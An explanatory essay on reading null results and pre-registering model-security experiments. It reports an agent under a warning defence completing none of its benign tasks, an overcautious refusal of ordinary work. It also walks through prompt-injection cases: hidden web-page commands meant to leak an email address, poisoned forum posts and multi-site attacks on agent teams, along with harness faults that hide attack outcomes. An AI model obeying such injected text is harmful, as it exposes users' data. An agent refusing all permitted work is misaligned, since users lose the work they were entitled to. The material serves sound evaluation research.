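# Reading a null result against a pre-registered hypothesis in model-security experiments

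## What does a null result leave to be decided?

Model-security experiments measure how easily an attacker can make a language model do something its developer wants to prevent, such as leaking private data or obeying a command hidden in a web page. In some of these experiments, a researcher pre-registers a prediction that some change will make a model easier or harder to attack. This means writing down the prediction, the methods and the rule for judging the outcome, then dating and freezing the document, all before any data exist. If the experiment then fails to detect the predicted difference, the outcome is a null result. A null result alone doesn't settle whether to drop the prediction, because the experiment may have given good grounds for dropping it or may have been too small to tell anyone much either way.

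In a hypothetical experiment, a developer has changed a model, and a researcher pre-registers the claim that the change raises the success rate of a certain attack by at least 15 percentage points. The researcher tries the attack repeatedly in two arms, one with the unchanged model and one with the changed model. An arm's attack success rate is the share of its trials in which the attacker reached the goal, as judged by a stated criterion. The effect size is the changed model's rate minus the unchanged model's rate.

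Suppose the researcher runs 20 trials per arm, and the attack succeeds 2 times on the unchanged model and 3 times on the changed one, a difference of 5 points. With 100 trials per arm, suppose it succeeds 10 and 12 times, a difference of 2 points. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the 100-trial result is enough to refute the 15-point claim, while the 20-trial result barely changes how plausible that claim is.

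All of this assumes that the two rates measure the same thing, which is often not the case. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable or on measurements of low validity. In the invented experiment, both arms use the same attack, goals and judging criterion, so the remaining question is statistical.

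### Why the p-value cannot settle it

The null hypothesis here is that the change has no effect, so both arms have the same true success rate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what that hypothesis predicts as the observed one, if the hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

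In the experiment with 20 trials per arm, the attack succeeded twice in one arm and three times in the other. If the change made no difference, those five successes would be divided between the arms at random. Two and three is the most even split possible, so every possible outcome is at least as uneven as the observed one, and the p-value is 1.00. For 10 and 12 successes in arms of 100 trials each, the p-value is 0.82.

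The 20-trial experiment has the highest possible p-value, yet it is the inconclusive one. So a high p-value does not measure how well an experiment supports "no effect". Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a large p-value often indicates only that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses, and that even a p-value of 1 leaves many other hypotheses highly consistent with the data.

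A researcher can make two kinds of error with such a test. A Type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, which here would mean announcing that the change weakens the model when it does not. A Type II error is failing to reject the null hypothesis when it is false, which here would mean missing a real weakness. The 0.05 threshold limits only Type I errors, and that limit applies over repeated samples, not to any single result. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, trace this to the theory of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, in which the threshold caps the share of true null hypotheses that a researcher would reject in the long run.

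The threshold does not limit Type II errors. Their frequency depends on the number of trials and the size of the true effect, and the probability of avoiding one is the power of the test. Even a study with a respectable power of 80% will miss the assumed effect 20% of the time, as Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results*. Anyone who reads a null result as "no effect" assumes that no Type II error has occurred, often without knowing how likely one was.

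Researchers speak of "accepting" the null hypothesis, which sounds like believing it and makes it easier to conclude "no effect" from "not significant". Neyman used "accept" only as shorthand for "do not reject", according to *Statistical significance and its critics*, which defends significance tests against calls to retire them. On that defence, the fault lies in the inference, since anyone who drew it as a rule would commit Type II errors very often.

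A 95% confidence interval contains every effect size that a test at the 0.05 level does not reject, whereas the p-value comes from testing only an effect of zero. If the assumptions hold, 95% of the intervals computed this way over many experiments will contain the true effect, though this does not mean that any single interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The intervals below combine Wilson intervals, a standard type of interval for a proportion, from each arm.

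| | 20 trials per arm | 100 trials per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, unchanged model | 2 (10%) | 10 (10%) |
| Successes, changed model | 3 (15%) | 12 (12%) |
| Effect size | +5 points | +2 points |
| p-value | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 95% interval for the effect | −17 to +27 points | −7 to +11 points |

With 20 trials per arm, the data are compatible with a change that makes the model much safer and with one that makes it much easier to attack. The registered 15-point rise is well inside the interval. With 100 trials per arm, the interval excludes a 15-point rise but still includes a rise of 11 points, so the change may still have an effect, but a smaller one than the researcher claimed.

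*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a similar pair of results. In its experiments, language models were given notes from a program analyser and asked to find vulnerabilities in code. True notes changed one model's accuracy by 2 points (interval −3 to +7, p = 0.52). In another model, false reassurances that the code contained the necessary check lowered detection of real vulnerabilities by 14 points compared with true notes (p = 0.125, on only 29 functions). Neither result is significant. A large gain from true notes is implausible, but the interval for the false reassurances runs from a 3-point to a 28-point loss. That interval excludes zero even though the test was not significant because the interval and the test come from different methods. It would be a serious mistake to treat the 14-point drop as evidence that false reassurances are harmless.

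### Absence of evidence

The standard statement of this problem comes from medicine, in a one-page note by the statisticians Altman and Bland (1995), *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to the habit of calling a clinical trial "negative" when it found no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial showed there is no difference, when usually it only failed to show that there is one.

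One clinical trial compared octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, an injection treatment, in patients with bleeding from swollen veins. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. It therefore had only a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference the investigators cared about existed. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval allowed differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A model-security experiment with only 20 trials can likewise produce a null result without ruling out a difference large enough to matter.

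The error can also build up across a literature. Altman and Bland describe an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving treatment, mostly streptokinase, after a heart attack. Only five of the trials reached significance, but when pooled, all 24 showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Because most of the trials were non-significant, doctors were slow to recognize that the treatment saved lives.

Despite thirty years of warnings, researchers still often read a non-significant result as showing no effect. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding, drawn from ten psychology journals. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treated the finding as showing no effect, and that only 4% to 8% openly raised the possibility that the effect exists but the study could not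 find it. None of the 599 specified a smallest effect of interest, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether an interval is narrow enough to rule out anything important.

Reporting confidence intervals helps keep readers from mistaking a non-significant result for "no effect", though some still make that mistake. Lytsy and colleagues cite research on Australian students, of whom 39% made it when they saw the result as a significance test and 13% when they saw it as a confidence interval.

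Even specialists in replication have misread null results. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated published experiments, including 15 effects that it treated as null results. One of its criteria counted a replication as successful if both the original and the repeat were non-significant, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, checking whether both confidence intervals lay inside a range of effects small enough to ignore. They chose a generous range, but only 4 of the 15 pairs met this stricter criterion, and the rest were inconclusive.

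### Four answers that need separate names

A prediction about an attack can have four outcomes, which careless writers confuse with one another. In the invented experiment, the smallest effect of interest is 15 points, the same figure as in the registered claim.

- Confirmed: the interval excludes zero in the predicted direction and does not exclude 15 points. A rise from 10 successes in 100 to 30 in 100 would do it.
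- Refuted: the interval excludes every effect of 15 points or more, as with 10 against 12 in 100.
- Inconclusive: the interval contains both zero and 15 points, as with 2 against 3 in 20.
- Phenotype-conditional: the effect differs between phenotypes, which are classes of models defined by observable behaviour, such as refusing outright or complying in part.

A null result rules out "confirmed", since the experiment did not detect the predicted difference. The other three remain possible. The phenotype-conditional case is easy to overlook because opposite effects can cancel in a total. For example, an overall change from 10 to 12 in 100 could combine a fall from 8 to 2 in 50 among models that refuse outright with a rise from 2 to 10 in 50 among models that comply in part.

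"Refuted" is a strong word for a statistical finding. Greenland and colleagues list it as a misinterpretation to say that the data refute an effect outside a 95% interval. Such an effect is incompatible with the data only if we accept all the assumptions behind the interval and the arbitrary choice of 95%. The warning is fair, but a registered claim still needs a word for failure, and "refuted" can be that word if readers take it to mean that the claim failed under the stated rule and the stated measurement.

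How the outcome is measured matters a great deal in security experiments. Maiorano (2026), in *Isolating LLM Alignment from Regex*, tested whether the safety training of Google's Gemini-2.5-flash blocks attacks once a keyword filter in front of the model is switched off. A program that searched the replies for stock refusal phrases found 0% blocked in all five attack categories, with the upper limit of every interval below 5%, and Maiorano declared the hypothesis refuted. When a language model judged the replies to reworded versions of some of the attacks, it counted 56% to 100% as blocked. That judge belonged to the same model family as the target and saw different prompts, so its figures may be unreliable too. Even so, the narrow intervals around 0% refute only the claim that the model refuses attacks using phrases the program can recognise.

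Some recent studies separate the description of a result from the verdict on the hypothesis. *Before the Choice* (2026) looked for traces, inside a language model, of the option it had not chosen. The registered test failed, and the paper closed the hypothesis as "NOT MET". It then stated that the result could still mean either that the information was not accessible in the model under those conditions or that the instrument could not read it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of whether models follow stated scoring rules, fixed numerical bands in advance for a clear yes, a clear no and anything in between, and judged detection separately from practical size. *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification* (2026), which tested for leaks of personal data, rightly uses "no detection" in its title, a weaker claim than "no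 effect".

"Nuanced" is a worse description of a null result than any of these. It may mean that the effect differs between kinds of model, which is a finding and needs its own evidence, or that the interval was too wide to tell. A reader can't know whether to sort the models by behaviour or run more trials. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, rightly recommends collecting more data when a result is plainly inconclusive. Calling every failed prediction "nuanced" also makes the claim impossible to refute. The word is best kept for phenotype-conditional results, where the effect has been shown to differ between kinds of model, and a difference between 2 in 20 and 3 in 20 doesn't show that.

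These problems are more acute in security because the people who read the result tend to want a particular outcome. An attack researcher who hopes for an effect can present 3 successes against 2 as a 50% increase that only needs a larger sample, while a defender, who often hopes for no effect, can present the same counts as proof that the change was safe. The defender's misreading is also easy to produce. Pawel and colleagues note that anyone who counts non-significance as success can virtually always achieve it by making the sample small enough. Altman and Bland thought the danger greatest where public health was at stake, and asked whether anyone could be comfortable that a lack of clear evidence meant a negligible risk. An operator about to release the changed model based on 40 trials faces the same question, because the interval still includes a 27-point rise in successful attacks.

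## What has to be fixed before the experiment runs?

Two people can interpret the same 40 trials in opposite ways if nobody settled beforehand what each result would mean. A good registration leaves the researcher no important choices to make after seeing the results, and it specifies which results would count against the prediction. Lakens (2019), in *The value of preregistration for psychological science*, thinks researchers don't generally appreciate the second requirement. A plan can describe its statistical test perfectly without specifying when the researcher would conclude that the prediction was wrong.

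### The contents of a registration

The hypothesis needs a direction and a size. "The change affects the model's security" fits almost any result. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and decides afterwards that the one that improved was the relevant one. Predicting "some increase" is nearly as hard to refute, because no experiment can tell a small enough increase from zero. Lakens argues that only a predicted range can fail a statistical test, and the range begins at the smallest effect of interest.

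In *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes*, Moutesidis (2026) tested an AI agent that searches for security holes, running it with and without a stage in which a second model checks its findings. The agent found a median of 25% of the listed flaws with the stage and 20% without it (p = 0.158). Moutesidis had set no margin for this outcome, so he could report only that he had detected no difference. For a follow-up experiment, he registered a requirement that the stage keep at least 90% of the true findings. It kept 93.8%, which would have been easy to present as a success without that requirement, but the lower confidence limit was 87.5%, so the stage failed the criterion.

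The registration must also identify the model exactly. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template in which researchers give the full version name, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", not just "GPT-4". For models accessed over the internet, they also give the date of access, since a provider may change a model's behaviour without changing its name. *Decision Hijacking* (2026), a study of attacks through injected instructions, enforced the model version in its main experiments by treating any reply from the wrong version as a failure.

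Prompts belong in the registration word for word, because small changes in wording can change behaviour. The registration should also include the limits on output length and retries, and sampling settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. These settings can change the result. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, compared two models as critics of software tests, one from the same company as the model that wrote the tests and one from a different company. An early analysis found an enormous difference between them (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). Almost all of it came from an output limit that had silently cut off the wordier model's replies, and after the correction the result was null.

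The success criterion and the judge who applies it need the same care. In Maiorano's experiment, two ways of judging gave very different results. Under Vaccaro's template, if the judge is a language model, the researcher states its version, its prompt and a procedure for cases where judges disagree or refuse to answer. The researcher also states how refusals by the model under attack will be treated, and this choice alone can change a verdict. Suppose the attack succeeds 10 times in 100 on the unchanged model, which never refuses outright, and 12 times in 100 on the changed model, which refuses 40 times. If refusals count as failed attacks, the effect is 2 points and the 15-point claim is refuted. If the researcher drops them, the changed model's rate becomes 12 in 60, the effect grows to 10 points with an interval from −1 to +23, and the result is inconclusive.

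The number of trials and the stopping rule have to be fixed together. A researcher who keeps testing the data until the result is significant will always get a significant result if they run enough trials, even if the change does nothing. Lakens notes that the false-positive rate can rise to 100% this way. A researcher who hopes for a null result is tempted to stop early instead.

Researchers have similar freedom in deciding which runs to exclude or repeat. For the agent experiment, Moutesidis's rule was to replace a run only if the infrastructure failed at the start, and he replaced none. Otterson ruled out repeating any run that had produced a valid result. When one run kept crashing, he wrote down before the fifth attempt that he would treat it as missing data if it failed again. The fifth attempt failed, and he recorded the run as missing.

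The last things to fix are the analysis and the verdicts. One analysis has to decide the outcome. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a test of whether reminders help a coding agent, named a primary analysis and several secondary ones that could not change the main conclusion. Otterson registered that each hypothesis would count as supported if p was below 0.05 in the predicted direction, and as not supported otherwise. This rule is clear, but it does not distinguish refuted hypotheses from inconclusive results. Otterson avoided the usual mistake by describing the null result as "no effect detectable at this design's power", though he had not calculated the power beforehand.

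A registered rule can also set the minimum data needed for a decision. Moutesidis (2026), in *The Fly That Stopped*, tested a scheduler meant to stop an automated attack tool from repeating itself, and required at least five targets on which the new and old schedulers differed. In one stage, the schedulers tied on seven of the nine targets. The new scheduler did better on the other two, but two targets were too few to allow a decision.

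### A model registration

For the invented experiment, the registration could be as short as this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The change raises the attack success rate by at least 15 percentage points. |
| Smallest effect of interest | A rise of 15 points. |
| Models | assistant-2026-08-01 (unchanged) and assistant-2026-09-15 (changed). The run halts if the server reports any other version. |
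| Attack | A command hidden in a web page tells the model to reveal the user's email address. The file prompts.txt holds every prompt word for word. |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0; at most 2,000 tokens of output. |
| Success criterion | The reply contains the address in any form, including a disguised one. |
| Judge | judge-3.2, with the prompt in judge.txt and no information about the arm. Two people settle any reply that it marks as unclear. |
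| Trials | 200 web pages, which a program assigns at random to the two arms (100 each, seed 4127) and runs in alternation. |
| Refusals | These count as failed attacks. |
| Exclusions | Only trials in which the server returns nothing after three attempts. With more than five of these in either arm, there is no verdict. |
| Stopping rule | The experiment ends after all 200 trials. Nobody sees the success counts before then. |
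| Analysis | The 95% interval for the effect, built from the Wilson intervals of both arms, decides the verdict. The researcher also reports Fisher's exact test, which cannot change it. |
| Confirmed | The whole interval lies above zero, and it reaches 15 points or more. |
| Refuted | The upper limit is below 15 points. |
| Inconclusive | The interval contains both zero and 15 points. |
| Pilot history | Six wordings of the hidden command, ten trials each, on the unchanged model only. |
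| Exploratory | Every other analysis. |

The three verdicts cover every interval the experiment could produce. An interval from +1 to +12 would refute the claim, even though the change seems to weaken the model a little. A researcher who wants to count that result as a success has to say so before the freeze. The 100 trials per arm should come from a power calculation. Because the experiment tests only one model, it can't support a phenotype-conditional verdict.

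The pilot used only the unchanged model so that nobody could pick the wording that produced the largest difference. *One Run Is Not Enough* reports a similar precaution. Its main question changed during development, but the change was based on runs without the memory feature and was made before any run with it.

A plan can also include branches. When researchers can foresee problems, Nosek and colleagues recommend registering a decision tree, such as one that specifies which test to use depending on whether the data meet an assumption. Vaccaro also allows branches that depend on pilot results, so a registration might say that the researcher will switch to a stronger, named attack if the first one never succeeds in the pilot. The branches must not depend on getting the hoped-for result. Nosek and colleagues point out that someone could register a plan to try a series of exclusion rules and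 stop at the first that gives p < 0.05. Readers could easily spot this, but the p-value would be worthless.

### Enforcing the freeze

A freeze has to show that the plan hasn't changed and that it predates the results. Researchers usually show that it hasn't changed with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, the usual method, changing even one character produces a completely different string, so anyone with the published hash can check a copy of the plan. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifiers for unsafe prompts, froze its plans this way. Two of the plans still open with the words "Draft, not frozen" because deleting those words would have changed the hash.

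A hash doesn't show when a file was created. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, states that its hashes establish that the plans are intact, but that the evidence for their dates is a line inside each document. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) acknowledges that only a private repository recorded the time of its freeze. Commits, the saved versions in a repository, carry dates, but these come from the author's own computer, and the author can set them to anything. Better evidence comes from a party the researcher doesn't control. Nosek and colleagues recommend an independent registry. Otterson published the plan for his second experiment in a public repository before the program to run it existed, and notes that this is still weaker than using a third-party registration service.

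Even accurate dates can leave some doubt about whether the analysis was fixed before anyone could see the results. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, the primary analysis reached its final form five minutes before the first commit of results. But the results may have been available before they were committed, and readers have to take the researchers' word for when someone could first have seen them.

Software can enforce some of this automatically. In Otterson's first experiment, the command for starting a run would not start it unless the protocol file matched the latest committed version byte for byte. A researcher could still edit the protocol and commit the edit, but each change would leave a dated entry in the history. His second experiment extended the check to the starting materials. The protocol file also fixed the random seed for the analysis, so that anyone can reproduce the intervals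 exactly.

Moutesidis also froze the analysis code in *The Fly That Stopped*, recording its hash before each campaign. The experiments ran from a separate copy of the repository, fixed at the frozen commit, because the code had once changed in the middle of a campaign. The records also pinned the versions of surrounding software. Even so, a command-line tool updated itself during one campaign and caused a series of failures, which triggered a registered halting rule.

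The frozen analysis program ran once, and Moutesidis kept its output regardless of the result. In the last stage, two of the ten planned targets proved unusable, and he reduced the sample to eight, reportedly before anyone inspected the results. The program was still written for ten. It returned a favourable p-value of 0.016 with the verdict "incomplete_pairs", and the campaign's notes contain the false claim that it computed no p-value. Moutesidis reports the conflict and counts the hypothesis as confirmed on the smaller sample. Because he did not quietly repair the program, readers who distrust the reduction can see exactly where the confirmation depends on it.

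### Why cheap experiments need this more

None of these checks can detect an experiment that the researcher ran before writing the plan. With human participants, cost limits how often that happens. An experiment on a model may cost pennies and take seconds, and it offers many defensible choices of wording, model, settings and scoring. Vaccaro argues that this combination makes it unusually easy to choose selectively. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun too, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave researchers fewer choices.

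To show how much results can depend on such choices, she tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. She crossed nine models with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which makes 2,430 versions of the experiment. On her index, zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1. Some of that spread presumably reflects real differences between models and questions, but a researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

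In a security experiment, the same freedom to choose the wording can make a claim look either supported or refuted. If a change has no effect and a researcher tries 20 wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%. A defender can instead search for a wording that rarely succeeds. With no successes in 100 trials in either arm, the interval's upper limit would be below 4 points, and the 15-point claim would count as refuted under the registered rule.

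The economist John Horton and his co-authors wrote that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, it is hard to see what registering it would achieve. Vaccaro replies that registration now has to discourage people from searching for a result that works, because high costs no longer do. She compares these experiments to reviews of existing studies, which researchers can also reanalyse endlessly at almost no cost. Registration now has wide support for such reviews.

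I find no difficulty in the comparison itself, but it leaves a practical problem.

A researcher can try many versions of an experiment and then register only the one that worked. In her template, Vaccaro therefore asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. She also asks for a statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can lie in response, as she concedes, though shared logs make lying riskier. Publishing the code doesn't solve the problem, because others can use it to repeat the final version but not to find out what the researcher tried before.

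A better option is to register the whole set of variants and a rule for combining their results. The invented experiment could test all six wordings of the hidden command and judge the change by the average result or the worst one. Either rule would give more evidence about the change than a single wording can, provided that the researcher reports every variant.

### Is pre-registration worth the trouble?

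The main argument for pre-registration is that people are bad at remembering what they predicted. Nosek and colleagues distinguish prediction from postdiction, in which a researcher uses the data to form an explanation. Both are useful, but hindsight makes an explanation feel like something the researcher expected all along. Choosing the test before seeing the data also protects the p-value, which loses its meaning when the data influenced that choice, because nobody can count the tests the researcher would have run had the data looked different.

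The best-known figures come from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary papers with Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of 152 ordinary papers and 44% of 71 Registered Reports. They suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both may explain the gap. It is hard to believe that 96% of psychologists' hypotheses are right, but the comparison can't show how much registration contributes by itself, because Registered Reports also guarantee that a null result won't prevent publication, and researchers may choose that format for riskier ideas. Nosek and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that the evidence was mostly correlational, with too few experiments to show that registration makes findings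 more reproducible.

Pre-registration also takes work. In *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow*, Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) asked 355 researchers, most of whom had registered a study, and summed up the answers as "better science but more work". Few AI researchers have had a reason to pre-register. According to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, AI venues did not require it, although NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021.

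Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues raise a deeper objection to registration in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020). They reject both the strong claim that it solves statistical problems, such as the false positives that accumulate over many tests, and the weak claim that it nudges people to think harder. They argue that how much we can learn from a test depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory behind it. If the match is poor, better statistical practice helps little, and they see little reason to expect that writing a plan will lead anyone to a better theory. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (2021) adds that statistical inference can be valid without registration.

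Both points seem largely right. If a program that searches for stock phrases can't recognise most refusals, naming it in a registration only preserves the mistake. But the objection doesn't address the problem of researchers choosing among defensible analyses after seeing the data. *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*, a reply to an earlier version of the paper by Szollosi and colleagues, accepts most of their arguments but still defends registration as a practical guard against bias. Ideally, a strong theory would determine the analysis, but few theories in psychology are that strong, and no theory of language models predicts how many points a change will add to an attack's success rate.

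Lakens offers a more modest defence that avoids much of the dispute. He argues that the plan should be written down so that other people can judge how severe the test was. Preventing bias alone would take only a mental note and a perfect memory. A severe test, an idea he takes from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, is one that would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. On this view, registration doesn't make a study any better, but it may reveal that the study was uninformative. For example, under the registered rule, the 20-trial version of the invented experiment could refute the 15-point claim only if the attack succeeded fewer times on the changed model than on the unchanged one. Anyone who read the plan could work that out before the first trial.

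Readers may still disagree about severity, and Rubin (2025) argues that registration doesn't always help them judge it. Lakens imagines a reviewer who finds an unplanned analysis convincing because it agrees with her own data. She then compares the plan with the raw data and discovers that the authors stopped early and calculated their outcome in eight ways, only one of which gave the result. Both of her opinions were reasonable, but she could reach the second only because she had a plan to compare with the data.

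The objection about weak theory also matters less for some security questions than for psychology. A developer testing whether a particular change makes a particular attack succeed more often can use the result without a theory that explains it. But a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about all changes of that kind needs a theory, which pre-registration doesn't provide.

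## Could the experiment have shown the effect at all?

A researcher can follow a good registration exactly and still get a null result that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. The hidden command may never have reached the model, or the judge may have missed the replies where the command worked. Running more trials can fix a small sample, but it doesn't fix these faults and can even make the conclusion worse.

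Suppose the invented change raises the attack success rate from 10% to 25%, but a bug leaves the command out of 40% of the web pages. Across all trials, the measured rates fall to 6% and 15%, and the measured effect shrinks from 15 points to 9. If 1,000 trials per arm produced those rates, the interval would run from 6 to 12 points, and a true claim would count as refuted under the registered rule.

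To guard against this, before reading the result the researcher applies a validity gate, a registered check that the experiment worked as intended.

### Did the attack reach the model?

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited a benchmark of attacks hidden in material that an AI agent reads during an ordinary task. The benchmark's harness, the software that sets up and runs the trials, was supposed to plant the attack text in an email, a file or a database. It planted the text only when a free-text field in the test description matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning. Of 43 attacks, 39 never reached the agent, but the harness still ran every test and counted it as an attack trial.

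Missing attacks should push the success rate towards zero, but in this benchmark a second fault hid the problem. Agents act through tools, such as functions for sending an email or querying a database. The harness recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's own task required that tool. When Shaw rescored 258 recorded attack runs by what the agent had done with the tool, the success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had a reported attack success rate of 62.8% but scored 0 in 43 on the repaired harness.

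So the audit mostly exposed false alarms, but in a comparison of two arms the same faults would produce a null result. If the harness delivers few attacks and counts ordinary tool use as a successful attack, both arms will score about the same regardless of what the change did. Nobody would suspect that null result, because the attack would appear to succeed often in both arms.

Shaw's repaired harness starts only if the attack text has a real location, the agent's task involves reading that location, the attacker's goal is achievable with the available tools, and the user's task can be completed. It also records whether the agent opened the planted material, which Llama 3.1 8B did in 41 of the 43 trials. No attack succeeded. Shaw cautions that this result discredits the earlier figure but does not show that the model is safe, because the attacks were not adapted to it.

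A harness can also fail after the attack is in place. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, launched four runs of a public benchmark, Agent Security Bench, with a message format that two of the models did not accept. The server rejected all 400 requests in each run. The benchmark can record an attack only as a success or a failure, so it reported a 0% attack success rate for all four runs.

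Partial failures are harder to notice. With a defence that puts markers around the user's task, between 64 and 71 of the 400 requests to another model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, were rejected in each run. In one of these runs, the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 30.0%, against 30.5% without the defence, so the defence appeared to have no effect. On the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, attack success rose from 30.3% to 35.6% with the defence. The rise did not pass the strictest test Bounite and Iklassov use, but the apparent null result came largely from counting rejected requests as stopped attacks.

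Even when the harness works, an agent that browses freely may never open the page that contains the attack. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) compared single web agents with teams of agents and recorded whether the agent had reached the attacker's material in each trial. If it hadn't, they labelled the trial inconclusive, unless the agent had avoided the material with an explicit warning, which they counted as a successful defence. In one attack, which relied on false advice in a forum post, agents built on GPT-5.2 leaked data in 61% of all trials but in 77% of those in which they had seen the post. In some of the trials where they hadn't seen it, the agents had met an error and given up before searching the forum, and in some they had summarised the post without reading it.

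The rule is sensible, but it depends on what the researcher counts as exposure. In another attack, one malicious site collected information about the team of agents and a second site used it. Malla and Siby counted only the second site as exposure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reached that site, and gave a warning in 92% of trials, so those trials count as resisted. But without extra safety instructions, the model had already given the first site the information in every trial.

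Dropping unexposed trials can also remove the effect under study. When Malla and Siby added safety instructions, single agents reached the forum post far less often, and exposure fell to between 25% and 50% for most of the models. Comparing only exposed trials would leave out much of that benefit. In the invented experiment, the gate should therefore test whether the command was delivered, which the harness controls, and the analysis should keep every trial where it was.

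### Could the model have carried out the attack?

An agent that can't use tools will never send an attacker anything, so Shaw gave each model ten trivial tool tasks with no attack in them. Three models completed all ten. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B completed none because it wrote text instead of making tool calls, and Shaw classes its security as "unmeasurable". Gemma 4 12B completed all ten, although an earlier report had described it as unable to use tools. Shaw traces the earlier failure to a test environment that did not match the tasks.

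Passing such a check once isn't enough, because a change or a defence may take the ability away. One defence that Bounite and Iklassov tested wraps a warning around the user's task. It cut attack success on Mistral-Nemo-12B by about 26 percentage points, but the share of cases in which the agent used any tool also fell, from 95% to 41%. In 76 of the 110 attacks that the defence stopped, the agent made no tool calls. Among the cases in which the agent still acted, attack success fell from 33% to 12%, so the overall drop reflects both some real protection and the agent's inactivity.

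Teams of agents can fail in the same way without any defence. Malla and Siby read the logs of 26 failed attacks on teams built on GPT models and found that in 22, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool. A table of attack success rates would make these agents look more secure.

### Two defences with the same zero

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) provides the clearest case for testing ordinary tasks alongside attacks. Yin compared two defences for an agent that can transfer money, send email, delete files and post comments. The approval-based defence blocks risky actions unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and restricts what an approved action may touch. The prompt-based defence combines an instruction to ignore any instructions in outside material with a filter for suspicious keywords.

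The experiment tested DeepSeek-chat on 30 malicious scenarios, each with 12 versions of the attack, for a total of 360 attack trials, and on 20 benign tasks. An attack counted as successful only if it had a real effect, such as an entry in the transfer ledger.

| | No defence | Approval-based | Prompt-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Model proposed the attacker's action | 49.2% | 49.7% | 23.3% |
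| Benign tasks completed | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Attack success was zero with both defences, so they look equally good on that measure alone, but the other rows show that they stopped the attacks in different ways. With the approval-based defence, the model fell for the attack about as often as with no defence, and the platform refused to carry out the action each time. With the prompt-based defence, the model still proposed the attacker's action in almost a quarter of the trials, but usually left out details the action needed, such as a recipient.

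Yin infers that the two zeros offer different guarantees. An attacker who can only influence the model can't forge the platform's record, so the first zero should hold for any model, provided the defence covers that kind of attack. The second depends on how one model reacts to a warning, and Yin expects it to fail with a stronger attacker or a different model.

The results on the benign tasks suggest a simpler explanation for the second zero. With the warning alone, attack success was also 0%, but the agent completed none of the 20 benign tasks. The keyword filter alone let 20% of the attacks through and allowed all 20 benign tasks. An agent that received the warning completed nothing for the user or the attacker, so its 0% attack success can't show whether the model recognises attacks.

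Yin's prediction that the prompt-based defence would break has mixed support. The full defence survived three rounds in which an attacker rewrote the attack after each failure. The warning alone survived seven, and Yin's further attempts to break it also failed. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, also gave two zeros, with 20 and 0 benign tasks completed. On the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark, the prompt-based defence let through 1.9% of 576 attacks, compared with 0.5% for the approval-based defence and 4.3% with no defence. The difference between the two defences narrowly missed significance on a two-sided test (p = 0.056).

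On the same benchmark, the agent completed 87.7% of the user's tasks with the prompt-based defence and only 79.7% with the approval-based one. The most striking part of the result, the contrast of 20 against 0, is therefore specific to a small testbed for which Yin wrote the scenarios, the defences and the sandbox, and tested mainly one model. All three attacks that got past the approval-based defence in banking were password changes, which its rules did not check, and it brought no significant gain on AgentDojo's travel, workspace and messaging tasks. The benign tasks were still worth including, because they were the only way to discover that one of the zeros came from an agent that did nothing.

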